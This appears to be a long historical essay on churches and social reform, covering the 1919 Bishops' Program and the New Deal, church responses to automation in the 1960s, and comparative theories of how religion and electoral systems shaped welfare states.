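Ryan dictated his best-known text in haste. It appeared on 12 February 1919 under the name of the National Catholic War Council, which the bishops had set up to coordinate Catholic war work. Only four bishops approved it, and some Catholics denied that these four could speak for the Church, according to *The Bishop's Program of Social Reconstruction*. The text's proposals closely resemble the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's reforms of the 1930s.

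| National Catholic War Council's *Program of Social Reconstruction* (1919) | New Deal law |
|---|---|
| Keep the national employment service | Congress rebuilt it with the states in 1933 |
| Guarantee workers' right to organise, and keep the War Labor Board | The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protected unions and created a new board, which did not set wages |
| State minimum wages, high enough for a man to support a family | The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set a federal minimum of 25 cents an hour, with no link to family needs |
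| Insurance against illness, disability, unemployment and old age, with industry paying most of the cost | The Social Security Act of 1935 covered unemployment and old age only; workers paid half of the pension contributions |
| Tax child labour out of existence | The 1938 Act banned most factory work under 16 |
| Public housing in large cities | The Housing Act of 1937 gave federal aid to local housing authorities |
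| Heavy taxes on high incomes and inheritances | The Revenue Act of 1935 raised both |
| A share for workers in industrial management | No equivalent |
| Part-ownership of industry by most workers | No equivalent |

In 1939 Edward Mooney, the archbishop of Detroit, counted eleven main proposals in the Program and concluded that ten had been wholly or partly put into effect. Ryan had chosen them with their adoption in mind. He wrote in the Program that the wartime government or important social and industrial groups had already accepted nearly all of its immediate proposals. Ohio's labour federation, for example, wanted a minimum wage, old-age pensions and insurance against sickness and unemployment, according to the pamphlet *Social Reconstruction*. Most of the resemblance between the Program and later policy therefore reflects ideas that many reformers already shared.

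The New Deal did least about the proposals that went beyond that stock. Ryan thought production would never reach its full potential while most workers remained "mere wage earners". He also wanted them to have a greater say in industrial management, including "the control of processes and machinery", a phrase he took from a group of British Quaker employers. No New Deal law gave workers that say. Ryan and the New Deal differed even on the purpose of insurance, since he considered state insurance a "lesser evil" that workers would need only until their wages were high enough for them to save.

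Ryan influenced how Catholics received the New Deal more than he influenced its design. Roosevelt quoted *Quadragesimo Anno* in his 1932 campaign and appointed Ryan to an industrial appeals board in 1934, and Ryan supported him in a national radio broadcast before the 1936 election. As a priest who had argued for similar laws since 1906, Ryan could credibly tell Catholic voters that the New Deal was not socialism.

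### Christian opponents of reform

The president of the National Association of Manufacturers complained to Gibbons in 1919 that the Program was socialist propaganda. Some bishops also distrusted Ryan's faith in government. After the Supreme Court struck down two federal child labour laws, Congress proposed a constitutional amendment in 1924 to allow such laws. Ryan supported it, but Cardinal William O'Connell of Boston argued that it would put the government between parents and their children. Massachusetts voters rejected the amendment by about three to one, and too few states ratified it.

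Most Protestant clergy who spoke about the early New Deal welcomed it. Arc describes right-wing dissenters as few and quotes a Mississippi Methodist who was pleased in 1933 to see the government attempt things the churches had wanted for 25 years. But ministers did not always speak for their congregations. *Religion 1931-1939* contrasts Protestant leaders who wanted a new social order with conservative members who wanted the churches to concentrate on God's commandments and the afterlife.

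James Fifield, a Congregational minister with a wealthy church in Los Angeles, organised the opposition. In 1935 he helped to found Spiritual Mobilization, which urged clergy to preach against the New Deal. He taught that a government that taxed some people to support others was breaking the commandments against stealing and coveting, and that people who relied on the state were making an idol of it. Ketteler had made a milder form of the argument about taxation in 1864, when he rejected Lassalle's plan for state-funded cooperatives. Businessmen, including J. Howard Pew of Sun Oil, gave Fifield large donations. But his organisation grew mainly in the 1940s, when the main laws were already in force, so it could not have prevented them. It did give employers a religious case against going further.

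### Did government relief replace church charity?

Christian critics of public welfare have often argued that it drives out charity. *Faith-Based Charity and Crowd Out During the Great Depression* (Gruber and Hungerman, 2005) tested this using the yearbooks of six Protestant denominations, which together had more than a fifth of the country's churches. It compared relief spending per resident with the churches' spending per member, excluding their own running costs, for each state and year from 1929 to 1939.

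A simple comparison of relief and church spending could mislead, because the Depression both increased the need for relief and reduced what church members could give. Gruber and Hungerman therefore looked for differences in relief that had nothing to do with local hardship. States received more money when their congressmen had served longer on the House Appropriations Committee, which controlled spending. When the committee's chairman, James Buchanan of Texas, died suddenly in 1937, relief in Texas fell by 15 per cent the next year, compared with an average fall of 2.5 per cent in other states. They used such changes after 1933 to estimate how much church spending fell for each extra dollar of relief that political influence brought to a state.

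An extra dollar of relief per resident reduced churches' charitable spending by 5.7 cents per member. About half of Americans were church members, so churches cut roughly 2.9 cents for every dollar the government spent. Churches had been spending less than a tenth as much as the New Deal later did, so this small cut was about 30 per cent of their charity. It accounts for nearly all of the fall in their charitable spending from $3.27 per member in 1929–32 to $2.30 in 1933–39.

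A second test used legal limits on state borrowing, which made it harder for some states to qualify for federal money. Its estimate was larger, at 6.2 cents, but nearly disappeared when Gruber and Hungerman left out one Presbyterian denomination. Their figures also include foreign missions and exclude the Catholic Church, so the size of the effect on local charity is uncertain.

The Christian Century instead reports that private aid collapsed between 1929 and 1931 and that religious leaders, even conservative southern ones, asked Washington to step in. Gruber and Hungerman found that church giving per member held fairly steady until 1933. Both accounts can be true, because even steady giving would have fallen far short of the need when millions lost their jobs. On either account, government relief provided far more help than it displaced.

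### Two broad parties and the workers they left out

Catholics made up about a sixth of the American population in the 1920s. Under proportional representation they could have supported a party of their own, but American elections gave each seat to the candidate with the most votes. The United States also had no equivalent of the Kulturkampf, which had united German Catholics behind the Centre Party. So reformers had to find support for their laws among both Democrats and Republicans, often state by state.

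Such campaigns could win a particular measure without gaining lasting power. Ryan could only advise politicians who had many other supporters to satisfy, whereas Brauns, the German priest who was minister of labour for eight years, could prepare unemployment insurance and see it through parliament.

Those supporters included the white southern Democrats, who chaired important committees in Congress and whose votes Roosevelt needed. The Social Security Act left farm and domestic workers out of both old-age and unemployment insurance. The National Labor Relations Act also excluded them, and the 1938 wage and hours law protected few of them. Most of the excluded workers were white, but nearly two-thirds of all Black workers worked in farming or domestic service.

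Historians disagree about why Congress excluded farm and domestic workers. Some emphasise southern employers, who wanted to keep Black labour cheap and dependent. Others point out that the Treasury asked Congress to leave these workers out of old-age insurance because collecting contributions from farms and private households would be hard. That difficulty was real, but it cannot explain why Congress also denied the same workers the right to organise.

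The white reformers had done little to prepare for this fight. Neither the Social Creed nor the Bishops' Program mentioned race. The Program also proposed keeping the number of women in industry as low as practicable, though it wanted equal pay for women who did the same work as men. Black churches had their own Social Gospel preachers, such as Reverdy Ransom, an African Methodist minister who opened a church and settlement house in Chicago in 1900. But most Black southerners could not vote, so southern congressmen had little reason to listen to their churches. Congress began covering regularly employed farm and domestic workers under old-age insurance in 1950, but it has never extended the National Labor Relations Act to them.

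## What did the churches do when automation reached the factory after 1945?

American and European churches often spoke about automation in the 1950s and 1960s, but they seldom campaigned on it, and there is little evidence that they changed how governments or employers responded. But the period is the closest precedent for today's argument over AI, because people then expected machines to replace workers on a large scale.

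### Why were people out of work?

Unemployment in the United States averaged 6.7 per cent in 1961 and stayed above 5 per cent for three more years, even though the economy was growing. Many people blamed automation. Others thought the unemployed lacked the right skills, or that consumers and government were spending too little to keep everyone employed.

President John F. Kennedy told Congress in May 1961 that mass unemployment during prosperity "would be intolerable". Four days later he sent a bill to retrain workers who lost their jobs to automation and other technical change, as Kremen recounts in *MDTA*. In the *Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962*, Congress found that many jobs stayed empty even when unemployment was high, because qualified people were scarce. The government paid trainees an allowance while they learned. By September 1965 the programme had cost $607 million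 for some 534,000 people, according to Frank Walsh's *Industry Aids Manpower Programs*, or about $1,100 each.

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of writers, economists and activists, thought that retraining could not solve the problem. In March 1964 it sent a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. Dissent's *The Triple Revolution* lists the civil rights leader Bayard Rustin and the union leader Ralph Helstein among the signatories.

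Most Americans received their share of the country's output through a job, so the committee reasoned that if machines could produce almost without limit and needed fewer and fewer workers, people without jobs would be unable to buy what the machines could make. Factories would then stand idle while people went without. The committee wanted the government to guarantee every family an adequate income "as a matter of right". For the transition, it proposed training 100,000 additional teachers a year, spending at least $2 billion a year on public works, and building up to a million low-cost homes a year. The government would also use its licensing powers to regulate the speed of automation.

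As evidence, the committee noted that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year since 1960. It estimated that over 8 million people wanted work, twice the official figure. But these figures did not prove that machines had caused the unemployment, since weak spending would also leave workers and factories idle. Taxes fell in 1964, spending on the Vietnam War then rose, and by 1966 unemployment was down to 3.8 per cent.

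Congress set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which reported in February 1966 that technology eliminated jobs but not work, and that slow growth in demand was the main cause of persistent unemployment. It still recommended 500,000 public service jobs and a minimum income for families. None of its members were clergy, though its chairman, the economist Howard Bowen, had written a book on the duties of businessmen for a Federal Council of Churches series.

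### The West Coast dockworkers' agreement

Some unions bargained directly over machinery. The best-known agreement covered the Pacific ports, where dockworkers had built up rules on the size of each crane load, the number of men in a gang and how often they had to handle the same cargo. The rules preserved jobs but left employers with little reason to buy machines.

On 18 October 1960 the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union gave up most of these rules. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers change their methods, bring in labour-saving equipment and stop hiring men they did not need. A basic gang for general cargo still had to include a winch driver, a hatch tender, two men to attach the loads and four to work in the hold. If the men handled cargo by hand, the employer had to add two more for unloading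 or four for loading. When an employer introduced a new method and the union disputed the crew size, the employer's number applied until the two sides or an arbitrator settled it. The agreement banned "speed up", but defined it as an onerous load on the individual worker, so higher output from better machinery did not count.

In return, the employers promised to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. The fund guaranteed the men a minimum number of hours' pay each week if the new methods reduced their work, but not if a decline in trade did. It also paid for retirement benefits, and the employers and the union could jointly require men to retire early. If the union stopped work in breach of the agreement, the employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day.

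The wage guarantee covered only men who were already fully registered, which left out casual workers and later recruits. Employers did not have to replace the registered men as they retired, so the union had in effect given up future jobs to protect its present members.

The ports were busy, so the fund hardly needed to support anyone's wages. According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, the fund had $13 million left in 1966, and the union paid a $1,200 bonus to each of 10,000 full-time men. The next contract dropped the weekly guarantee and raised the lump sum on retirement to $13,000. Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, concluded in 1979 that membership had fallen but "no one has been laid off", as quoted in Air Freight News. He was hardly a neutral judge. Shipping containers reopened the dispute, and in July 1971 some 15,000 dockworkers began the first coastwide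 strike in 23 years, largely over job security and who would handle the containers.

Nothing in the 1960 agreement suggests that a church had any part in it. The union was also an unlikely partner for Catholic clergy, since the Congress of Industrial Organizations had expelled it in 1950 for following the Communist line. In its yearly Labor Day statement, issued six weeks before the signing, the National Catholic Welfare Conference (1960), the American bishops' national office, recommended joint councils of employers and unions in each major industry. The idea was close to Pius XI's vocational bodies, but the statement did not mention automation.

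Clergy could matter on the docks when workers had no union they could trust. In New York, the Jesuit John Corridan campaigned in the early 1950s against racketeers who controlled hiring. The Pacific dockworkers did not need a priest to speak for them because their union could close every port on the coast.

### What American churches asked for

By Labor Day 1961, both main church bodies had taken up automation. The National Council of Churches, which had succeeded the Federal Council in 1950, called it "of critical concern to the churches". Its *Labor Sunday Message, 1961* accepted that automation might not reduce the total number of jobs in the long run, but warned that some displaced workers might never work again. The council wanted retraining, help with moving, better provision for retirement and benefits that workers could keep when they changed jobs. It also told labour to accept new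 techniques. Above all, it wanted full employment, which it thought required fiscal and monetary policy because employers and unions could not achieve it alone.

The national commission reached much the same view five years later. Kennedy's economic advisers already held it in 1961, however, so the commission's agreement is not good evidence of the council's influence.

The Catholic statement that year came from the Welfare Conference's Social Action Department, directed by the priest George Higgins. The department asked how the economy could grow fast enough to replace the jobs lost to automation, and how to retrain or relocate workers in depressed areas, according to Sullivan's *Catholic Social Thought on Labor-Management Issues, 1960-1980*. It posed these questions for a national conference of employers and unions to answer. Kennedy had sent his retraining bill to Congress three months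 before either church message appeared, so the messages could not have prompted it, though the churches may have helped to make retraining respectable. The National Council's concern with unemployment did predate the bill, since its *Policy Statements* include one on the subject from June 1958.

Both bodies soon gave more attention to race and poverty. The Welfare Conference's *Labor Day Statement* (1963) mentioned automation as a subject of earlier years and then discussed only equal opportunity in employment. Its *Labor Day Statement* (1964) began with the "age of Automation" but was mostly about poverty, unemployment and racial injustice. In it, Higgins's department argued that collective bargaining could not end mass unemployment and that government had to do more. Johnson had signed the main anti-poverty law a few weeks earlier.

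It was reasonable for the churches to put civil rights ahead of automation. Black unemployment was about twice the white rate, and Black ministers were leading a mass movement. The National Council made no effort over automation comparable to its 1964 campaign for the Civil Rights Act, when it organised letters and visits to midwestern senators, whose votes helped end the southern filibuster.

Other Protestants thought jobs were the lesser part of the problem. A National Council study conference in 1962 worried about "the emptiness of free time" as well as employment, according to Christianity Today's *NCC Study Report* (1962). *Autocracy of Automation* (1964), in the same evangelical magazine, called unemployment "only the surface" of the problem and blamed a culture that drained people of dignity, a diagnosis that gave legislators very little to act on.

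The churches took up the guaranteed income mainly through the campaign against poverty. The Christian Century, a liberal Protestant weekly, wrote sympathetically about the idea in April 1964. A contributor to Christianity Today replied in the *Review of Current Religious Thought* (1964) that it might founder on "the rock of original sin". In February 1968 the National Council's board supported a guaranteed income "as a matter of right", a phrase the Triple Revolution committee had used. *NCC Board Passes Sweeping Political Policies* reports that the board recommended no particular scheme. Martin Luther King Jr., a Baptist minister, also wanted a guaranteed income, and spoke of the "triple revolution" in a sermon four days before his murder in April 1968. The Unitarian Universalist Association's *Poor People's Campaign 1968 General Resolution* (1968) endorsed a guaranteed minimum income as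 one of the goals of the campaign King had planned.

Church bodies were most specific when they testified to Congress. In 1968 Catholic, Protestant and Jewish witnesses jointly supported a bill to create one million public jobs, as the Rochester Courier Journal reported, but Congress did not pass it. Two years later the same three groups backed President Richard Nixon's Family Assistance Plan, which would have given poor families with children a basic income. Sullivan records their objection that training would not help most poor families, because the head of the family already had a job. They also wanted mothers of school-age children to be able to stay home without losing benefits. The House passed the plan, but the Senate never did.

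### Two encyclicals and the factory chaplains

*Mater et Magistra* (John XXIII, 1961), the main Catholic text of the period, mentions automation only briefly, in a list of recent changes that includes nuclear energy, synthetic materials and the first journeys into space. John XXIII expected modern production to demand more skill, so he wanted workers to have more time for training. He also thought governments now had better means of preventing mass unemployment, and he wanted employment for as many people as possible.

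John XXIII was more favorable than Pius XII had been to giving workers a say in the firm. He wrote that they should have an active part in its business and that managers must not treat them as "mere cogs in the machinery". But he prescribed no fixed form of participation and insisted that a firm needed unity of direction, so he did not settle the German dispute over codetermination. He added that public authorities and national institutions made the most important decisions, and that workers should be represented in those bodies too.

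His most practical proposal for sharing the gains from new equipment was that large companies paying for expansion out of their own profits, as many were, should give their workers shares. He acknowledged that several advanced countries were already spreading ownership more widely. In the United States the encyclical irritated some conservative Catholics, and William F. Buckley's *National Review* dismissed it as trivial.

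Twenty years later, John Paul II (1981) dealt with technology much more directly in *Laborem Exercens*. He called it "undoubtedly man's ally", but warned that it could become almost an enemy when it took away workers' jobs, satisfaction or responsibility. He reasoned that labour must have priority over capital because machines are the product of human work. He concluded that workers had a claim to share in management, profits or ownership.

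John Paul II also held that responsibility for unemployment extended beyond the firm. He used the term "indirect employer" for the state and other institutions that influence the terms on which a firm can hire. These institutions had a duty to plan for employment, though not through central government alone, and to support people who could not find work. He derived the right to unemployment benefit from the principle that the earth's goods are for everyone. Unlike the Triple Revolution committee, which had wanted to separate income from employment, he still wanted suitable work for everyone capable of it. The encyclical was most obviously relevant to politics in Poland, where the Solidarity union was fighting for the right to exist, but that dispute was about freedom to organise, not machinery.

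British churches sent clergy into the factories. In 1944 Leslie Hunter, the Anglican bishop of Sheffield, appointed Ted Wickham as a chaplain to the city's steelworks. Wickham and his colleagues talked with men at their machines and led discussions during breaks. Other industrial cities set up similar missions. The chaplains needed the goodwill of both managers and unions to enter the factories, which discouraged them from taking sides. They heard about new machinery at first hand but took no part in negotiations over how it was introduced.

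The World Council of Churches, an international body of Protestant and Orthodox churches, discussed technical change at its 1966 *World Conference on Church and Society* in Geneva. Many delegates came from Asia, Africa and Latin America, and they were more concerned about the gap between rich and poor countries than about automation in rich ones.

### Why the churches had so little influence

High employment is the best explanation. Fear of automation faded in the United States as jobs became plentiful after 1964. West Germany was so short of workers in the early 1960s that its employers recruited abroad. Christian Democrats led the West German government, which gave churchgoers the political access that American reformers lacked. But few of the party's voters were losing jobs to machines, so it had little reason to act.

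*Laborem Exercens* appeared when unemployment in Western Europe was rising fast, so high employment cannot explain why the encyclical had so little effect on employment policy. By then many governments were more concerned with inflation and were unlikely to adopt the kind of planning John Paul II recommended.

Strong unions also left the churches with less to do. Mill workers in the 1830s had no vote and little bargaining power, so they needed Oastler and Ashley. American dockworkers and car workers in 1960 could win guarantees through their unions. When governments wanted advice on automation, they asked economists.

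Farm workers, whom Congress had left out of the main labour law in 1935, were in a much weaker position, and the churches intervened more directly on their behalf. The Catholic Labor Day statement of 1966 supported their right to organise, and in 1968 the National Council of Churches backed Cesar Chavez, who was leading a strike of Californian grape pickers. In 1970 a committee of Catholic bishops, with Higgins as its adviser, helped mediate the contracts that ended the five-year strike.

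## How much did religion matter to the welfare states that resulted?

Every industrial country eventually protected its workers, but some did far more than others. In 1994 taxes and benefits reduced the poverty rate by 13 per cent in the United States and by 82 per cent in Sweden, according to *Electoral Institutions and the Politics of Coalitions* (Iversen and Soskice, 2006). Religion probably had little effect on whether a country protected its workers at all. It had more effect on who joined the labour movement in building the welfare state, and those allies influenced how people paid for benefits and who provided services.

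### Similar laws from opposing parties

Karl Polanyi, the economist who called labour a "fictitious commodity", traced the demand for protection back to machinery. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), he argued that expensive machines are profitable only if they run without interruption, so their owners had to be able to buy labour and materials at any time. Markets in labour, land and money expanded to meet this need, and people then sought protection from the resulting insecurity. Polanyi called the spread of the market and the reaction against it a "double movement".

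As evidence, he listed the different groups that had supported protective laws. Conservative and Liberal governments both worked on the British factory acts. Catholics and Social Democrats helped pass such laws in Germany, as did the Church's most militant supporters in Austria. In France, the Church's enemies passed what he called "almost identical laws". If believers and anticlericals passed nearly the same laws, religious conviction cannot have been necessary for them.

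Polanyi's argument works best for factory hours. The German parties, for instance, voted almost unanimously on them in 1887. It works less well for social insurance, because countries made different choices about whom to cover and who should pay. Manow and van Kersbergen accept that the labour market created the need for protection, but object that Polanyi never explained how hardship led to legislation. The parties that wrote the bills and found the votes had different supporters to satisfy.

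### Labour strength and the three regimes

From the late 1970s, a group of scholars attributed the differences between welfare states to the strength of labour, arguing that workers with large unions and strong socialist parties could make governments provide generous benefits. Sweden fits this explanation well, and so does the United States, where unions were weaker and no large socialist party existed. The sociologist Walter Korpi was still defending this explanation in a 2006 article, which Iversen and Soskice answered in *Distribution and Redistribution*.

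Catholic countries are harder to explain this way. Christian democratic governments spent about as generously on welfare as Scandinavian ones did, and the political scientist Harold Wilensky concluded in 1981 that Catholicism had mattered even more than the power of the left.

Social Democrats also rarely won a majority alone. *Wahlregeln, Klassenkoalitionen und Wohlfahrtsstaatsregime* (Manow 2007) criticises a common measure of labour's influence, which adds up labour parties' share of cabinet posts over the years. A minority government made up only of Social Democrats counts as entirely theirs, even if it needed a farmers' party to pass its laws. The measure therefore credits labour with policies that farmers had insisted on.

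The Danish sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen argued in *The Three Worlds of Welfare Capitalism* (1990) that how much a country spent mattered less than what the spending did, especially whether it let people live decently without selling their labour. He called this "decommodification" and sorted rich countries into three regimes.

| Regime | Typical countries | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Social democratic | Sweden, Norway, Denmark | Benefits for all citizens, generous enough to satisfy the middle class, with many public services |
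| Conservative | Germany, Austria | Separate insurance for different occupations, with benefits that depend on earlier pay |
| Liberal | United States, Canada | Modest benefits, often only for people who can prove need; others rely on private cover |

Researchers still use these categories, but some countries do not fit them. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Manow 2004) points out that Esping-Andersen first classed the Netherlands as social democratic and later as conservative. The conservative regime was supposed to keep mothers at home, yet in the 1990s public childcare covered 99 per cent of French and 95 per cent of Belgian children aged three to five, compared with 83 per cent in Sweden. Esping-Andersen attributed the three regimes to class alliances, but he did not explain why the middle class joined workers in some countries and not in others.

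Kees van Kersbergen, a Dutch political scientist, offered an explanation for the conservative group in *Social Capitalism* (1995). He argued that Christian democratic parties had inherited the supporters of the Catholic parties that formed between about 1870 and 1914. These included workers, farmers and employers, so each party had to settle their conflicts internally, which he called the "politics of mediation". The parties did so with benefits that were generous but preserved differences in status and favoured families with a male breadwinner. The benefits gave each group a reason to stay with the party. National differences depended on which groups were strongest in each party.

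This account fits the German Centre Party and the Christian unionists who later formed the labour wing of the CDU. But it leaves open how much Catholic teaching mattered, because any party that needed both workers' and employers' votes might have reached a similar compromise. Van Kersbergen later put less weight on doctrine and withdrew his earlier view that Protestantism had contributed nothing.

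### How the middle class chose its allies

Torben Iversen and David Soskice supplied the reason Esping-Andersen left out, arguing that the electoral system determines whether the middle class does better by allying with the poor or with the rich.

Suppose voters fall into three equal groups, with incomes of $20,000, $60,000 and $120,000. The government can collect nothing from a low earner, at most $6,000 from a middle earner and at most $24,000 from a high earner, and it pays out whatever it collects. A low earner must gain at least as much as a middle earner, and a middle earner at least as much as a high earner. Iversen and Soskice justify this rule by pointing out that in rich democracies the poor almost always gain from taxes and benefits and the rich lose.

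Under proportional representation, which gives parties seats in line with their votes, each group has its own party. None has a majority, so the middle party must choose a partner. If it joins the low earners' party, the two collect the full $30,000 and take $15,000 each. After paying $6,000 in tax, the middle earner gains $9,000. If it joins the high earners' party, the partners must still give the low earner as much as the middle earner gains, which leaves less to share, so the middle earner gains only $6,000.

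A majoritarian system, where the leading candidate in each district wins the seat, usually has only two large parties. The centre-left party combines low and middle earners, and the centre-right party combines middle and high earners. Both need middle earners' votes, so both promise the policy middle earners like best, which is to tax only high earners and share the money between middle and low earners. That would be worth $12,000 to a middle earner. But voters cannot enforce the promise, and the other group in the party may take control after the election.

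| Who governs | Low earner | Middle earner | High earner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition of low and middle earners' parties | +$15,000 | +$9,000 | −$24,000 |
| Coalition of middle and high earners' parties | +$6,000 | +$6,000 | −$12,000 |
| Either large party, if it keeps its promise | +$12,000 | +$12,000 | −$24,000 |
| Centre-left party under low earners' control | +$30,000 | −$6,000 | −$24,000 |
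| Centre-right party under high earners' control | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A broken promise costs the middle earner more if the centre-left is in power. If each party has an 80 per cent chance of keeping its word, a vote for the centre-left is worth 0.8 × $12,000 − 0.2 × $6,000, or $8,400, and a vote for the centre-right is worth 0.8 × $12,000, or $9,600. The centre-left can win only if voters trust its leader more, in this case by putting the chance that it keeps its word at about 87 per cent or higher. If voters' trust in the two leaders varies at random over the same range from one election to the next, the centre-right wins two-thirds of the time.

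Iversen and Soskice compared this prediction with the governments of 17 democracies between 1945 and 1998, leaving out purely centrist ones.

| | Years of left government | Years of right government |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional systems | 342 | 120 |
| Majoritarian systems | 86 | 256 |

The right governed for 26 per cent of these years under proportional systems and 75 per cent under majoritarian ones. All eight majoritarian countries had more years of right government than left, and eight of the nine proportional countries had more years of left. Germany was the exception, with 34 years of right government and 16 of left. Iversen and Soskice suggest that the CDU behaved unlike an ordinary conservative party because lower-income groups bargained within it. "Left" here means only to the left of the average government, so a coalition that included Christian democrats could count as left.

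They also found, in data covering 14 countries, that governments further to the right did less to reduce inequality. Stronger unions went with more redistribution in the same analysis, although that result was less certain. The model therefore adds to the labour-strength explanation without refuting it. Elkjaer and Iversen (2022) found that inequality before taxes and benefits had risen sharply everywhere since the early 1980s, but that governments had still done much to compensate the middle class. The United States was a large exception.

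The pattern in the table is well established, but the middle class's fear of broken promises may not cause it. Döring and Manow (2017), in *Is Proportional Representation More Favourable to the Left?*, treat that fear as one of three possible explanations. Another is that left-wing voters tend to live close together in industrial cities, where their party wins seats by needlessly large margins. Iversen and Soskice tested whether the right's advantage in turning votes into seats explained who governed, and found no significant effect.

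The political scientist Jonas Pontusson and a co-author think the distances between incomes matter more. In their view, middle earners side with the poor when their incomes are closer to those of the poor than to those of the rich. In the example above, the middle earner makes $40,000 more than the low earner and $60,000 less than the high earner, so by this reasoning the low and middle earners might ally under any electoral system.

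### Farmers in the north, Christian democrats on the continent

Iversen and Soskice's model treats the middle class as a single group, so it cannot explain why Sweden and Germany, which both have proportional systems, built such different welfare states. Manow and van Kersbergen argue that different parties represented the middle class in the two countries, and that past conflicts between church and state determined which parties those were.

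A two-party system tends to absorb every other conflict into the one between left and right. British Nonconformists, for instance, had opposed the Church of England through the Liberal Party, and when Labour displaced the Liberals, they had to work inside Labour. In a system with more parties, a second conflict can have its own parties. Most of these parties were older than proportional representation, but the two-round elections common on the continent before 1914 had also allowed several parties to survive.

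In the Nordic countries nearly everyone was Lutheran and the church was part of the state, so a religious party had little to defend. These countries also industrialised late, so many people still worked on farms when most of the population gained the vote, and farmers formed their own parties. In much of continental Europe, liberal governments fought the Catholic Church over schools and poor relief, and Catholics formed parties to protect the Church. Manow compared how the parties performed from 1945 to 1999 in four Nordic and seven continental countries.

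| | Average vote, Nordic | Average vote, continental | Average years in government, Nordic | Average years in government, continental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers' parties | 15.5% | 1.7% | 18.2 | 2.1 |
| Christian democrats | 3.0% | 30.1% | 6.4 | 43.5 |
| Social Democrats | 36.7% | 28.8% | 44.7 | 34.3 |

Nordic Social Democrats therefore looked to farmers for support, while those in continental Europe had to ally with Christian Democrats. Manow and van Kersbergen call these alliances "red-green" and "red-black".

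Denmark is a clear example of the first. In 1933, during the Depression, the Social Democrats reached an agreement with the liberal farmers' representatives. Workers got social reforms and more public spending, along with a one-year wage freeze and a ban on strikes and lockouts. Farmers got 20 million kroner off their property taxes, cheaper loans, debt relief and a devaluation that made their exports more competitive. Sweden reached a similar agreement the same year, and Norway followed in 1935.

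Farmers also influenced what kind of benefits people received. Social Democrats had favoured benefits that varied with income, but smallholders with irregular incomes could not contribute steadily. The farmers' parties therefore wanted a flat-rate benefit for everyone, funded by taxes. They preferred taxes on consumption, which would shift the cost from landowners to people in the towns. So the universal benefits that Esping-Andersen called social democratic owed a good deal to farmers' self-interest.

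This may partly explain why countries with proportional representation rely heavily on consumption taxes, a fact that Hays (2021) raises in *Taxing the Tails in a Global Economy*. That reliance is odd if their governments exist to tax the rich for the benefit of everyone else.

Christian democrats had no reason to object to insurance based on wages. If workers and office staff each mostly paid for their own group's benefits, the party could offer security to both without moving much money between classes. It could also direct public money to Catholic hospitals, nurseries and old people's homes. This is one reason church organisations on the continent provide many social services at public expense, while the Nordic state provides most of them itself.

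The alliances also responded differently to lost jobs. Many Scandinavian farmers in the 1930s saw that agriculture would never again employ as many people. They had little use for an unemployment benefit that supported workers until their old jobs returned, and wanted help moving to industry and services. Farmers' parties could still press for this in the 1950s and 1960s, when agriculture lost most of its workers. On the continent, the heavy losses came in industry in the 1970s and 1980s, and Christian democrats played the largest part in the response.

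The argument is most convincing about Nordic farmers, who had an obvious material reason to want flat-rate benefits and the votes to get them. It is weaker for continental Europe, where Christian democrats sometimes inherited contributory insurance. Bismarck introduced it in Germany in the 1880s for his own reasons, more than sixty years before the CDU took office. The CDU kept and extended a system that suited it.

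### France, Italy and Switzerland

France has a contribution-based welfare state much like Germany's, but it never had a lasting Christian democratic party, despite one of the fiercest conflicts between church and state in Europe. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas attributes this to the Church's support for the republic's opponents, which made a Catholic party look like a party of the republic's enemies once the republic had won. One such party, the Mouvement Républicain Populaire, did well after 1945 under proportional representation, but it declined in the 1950s and disappeared in the 1960s, after France returned to two-round elections.

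Manow and van Kersbergen concede that France does not fit their theory well. In 2006 they stressed how marginal the Mouvement had been, but a year later Manow wrote that its importance for the post-war welfare state could hardly be overestimated. Both descriptions are defensible, since the party was briefly large just when France was building its social security system. But a theory that fits a weak party as easily as a strong one is hard to test.

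The conflict's effect on French schools and childcare is easier to see. Religion influenced the French welfare state partly through the Church's opponents. Republicans built public nursery schools to take young children out of the Church's hands, and this is the best explanation for the high French childcare figure.

Anticlerical liberals had begun the Italian welfare state too, but after 1945 the Christian Democrats dominated every government, averaging 37.9 per cent of the vote until 1992. They kept their main rivals, the Communists, out of power, so they built the welfare state largely on their own terms, without a balanced alliance with the left like those in Austria or Belgium. They rewarded supporters with pensions and benefits, which gave them an organisation that did not depend on the bishops. Italian and German Christian democrats could draw on the same papal encyclicals, so Catholic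 teaching cannot explain why their welfare states differed so much.

Taxes and benefits reduced inequality in Switzerland by only 9 per cent, compared with an average of 28 per cent in other proportional systems, even though its parties and electoral system should have produced a generous welfare state. It adopted proportional representation in 1919 and had both a Catholic party, with about 21 per cent of the vote after 1945, and a farmers' party with more than 10 per cent. Iversen and Soskice left Switzerland out of their count because all the main parties share the government permanently, so no coalition can exclude the right.

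Swiss voters can also overturn laws by referendum. They rejected a national sickness and accident insurance law in 1900 and a pension law in 1931, and the country had no national old-age pension until 1948. Reformed Protestant conservatives organised several successful referendums against social legislation. But they could win only because the constitution provided for these votes and many other people also wanted to keep power in the cantons. Manow and van Kersbergen regard Swiss federalism itself as a settlement of an earlier religious conflict, which would make religion an indirect cause.

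### Did Reformed Protestantism delay welfare?

Manow argues that Calvinist and free-church distrust of state welfare held back social insurance in the Netherlands, Switzerland, Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. His figures for Europe show the share of people working outside agriculture who had social insurance.

| | 1890 | 1910 | 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Austria, Belgium | 17.2% | 40.3% | 64.9% |
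| Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland | 0% | 22% | 63.4% |
| Italy, France | 1.5% | 12.2% | 52.6% |
| Netherlands, Switzerland, Britain | 1.5% | 8.4% | 57.6% |

The Reformed countries were clearly behind in 1910, but so were Catholic Italy and France, which by 1930 had fallen behind them.

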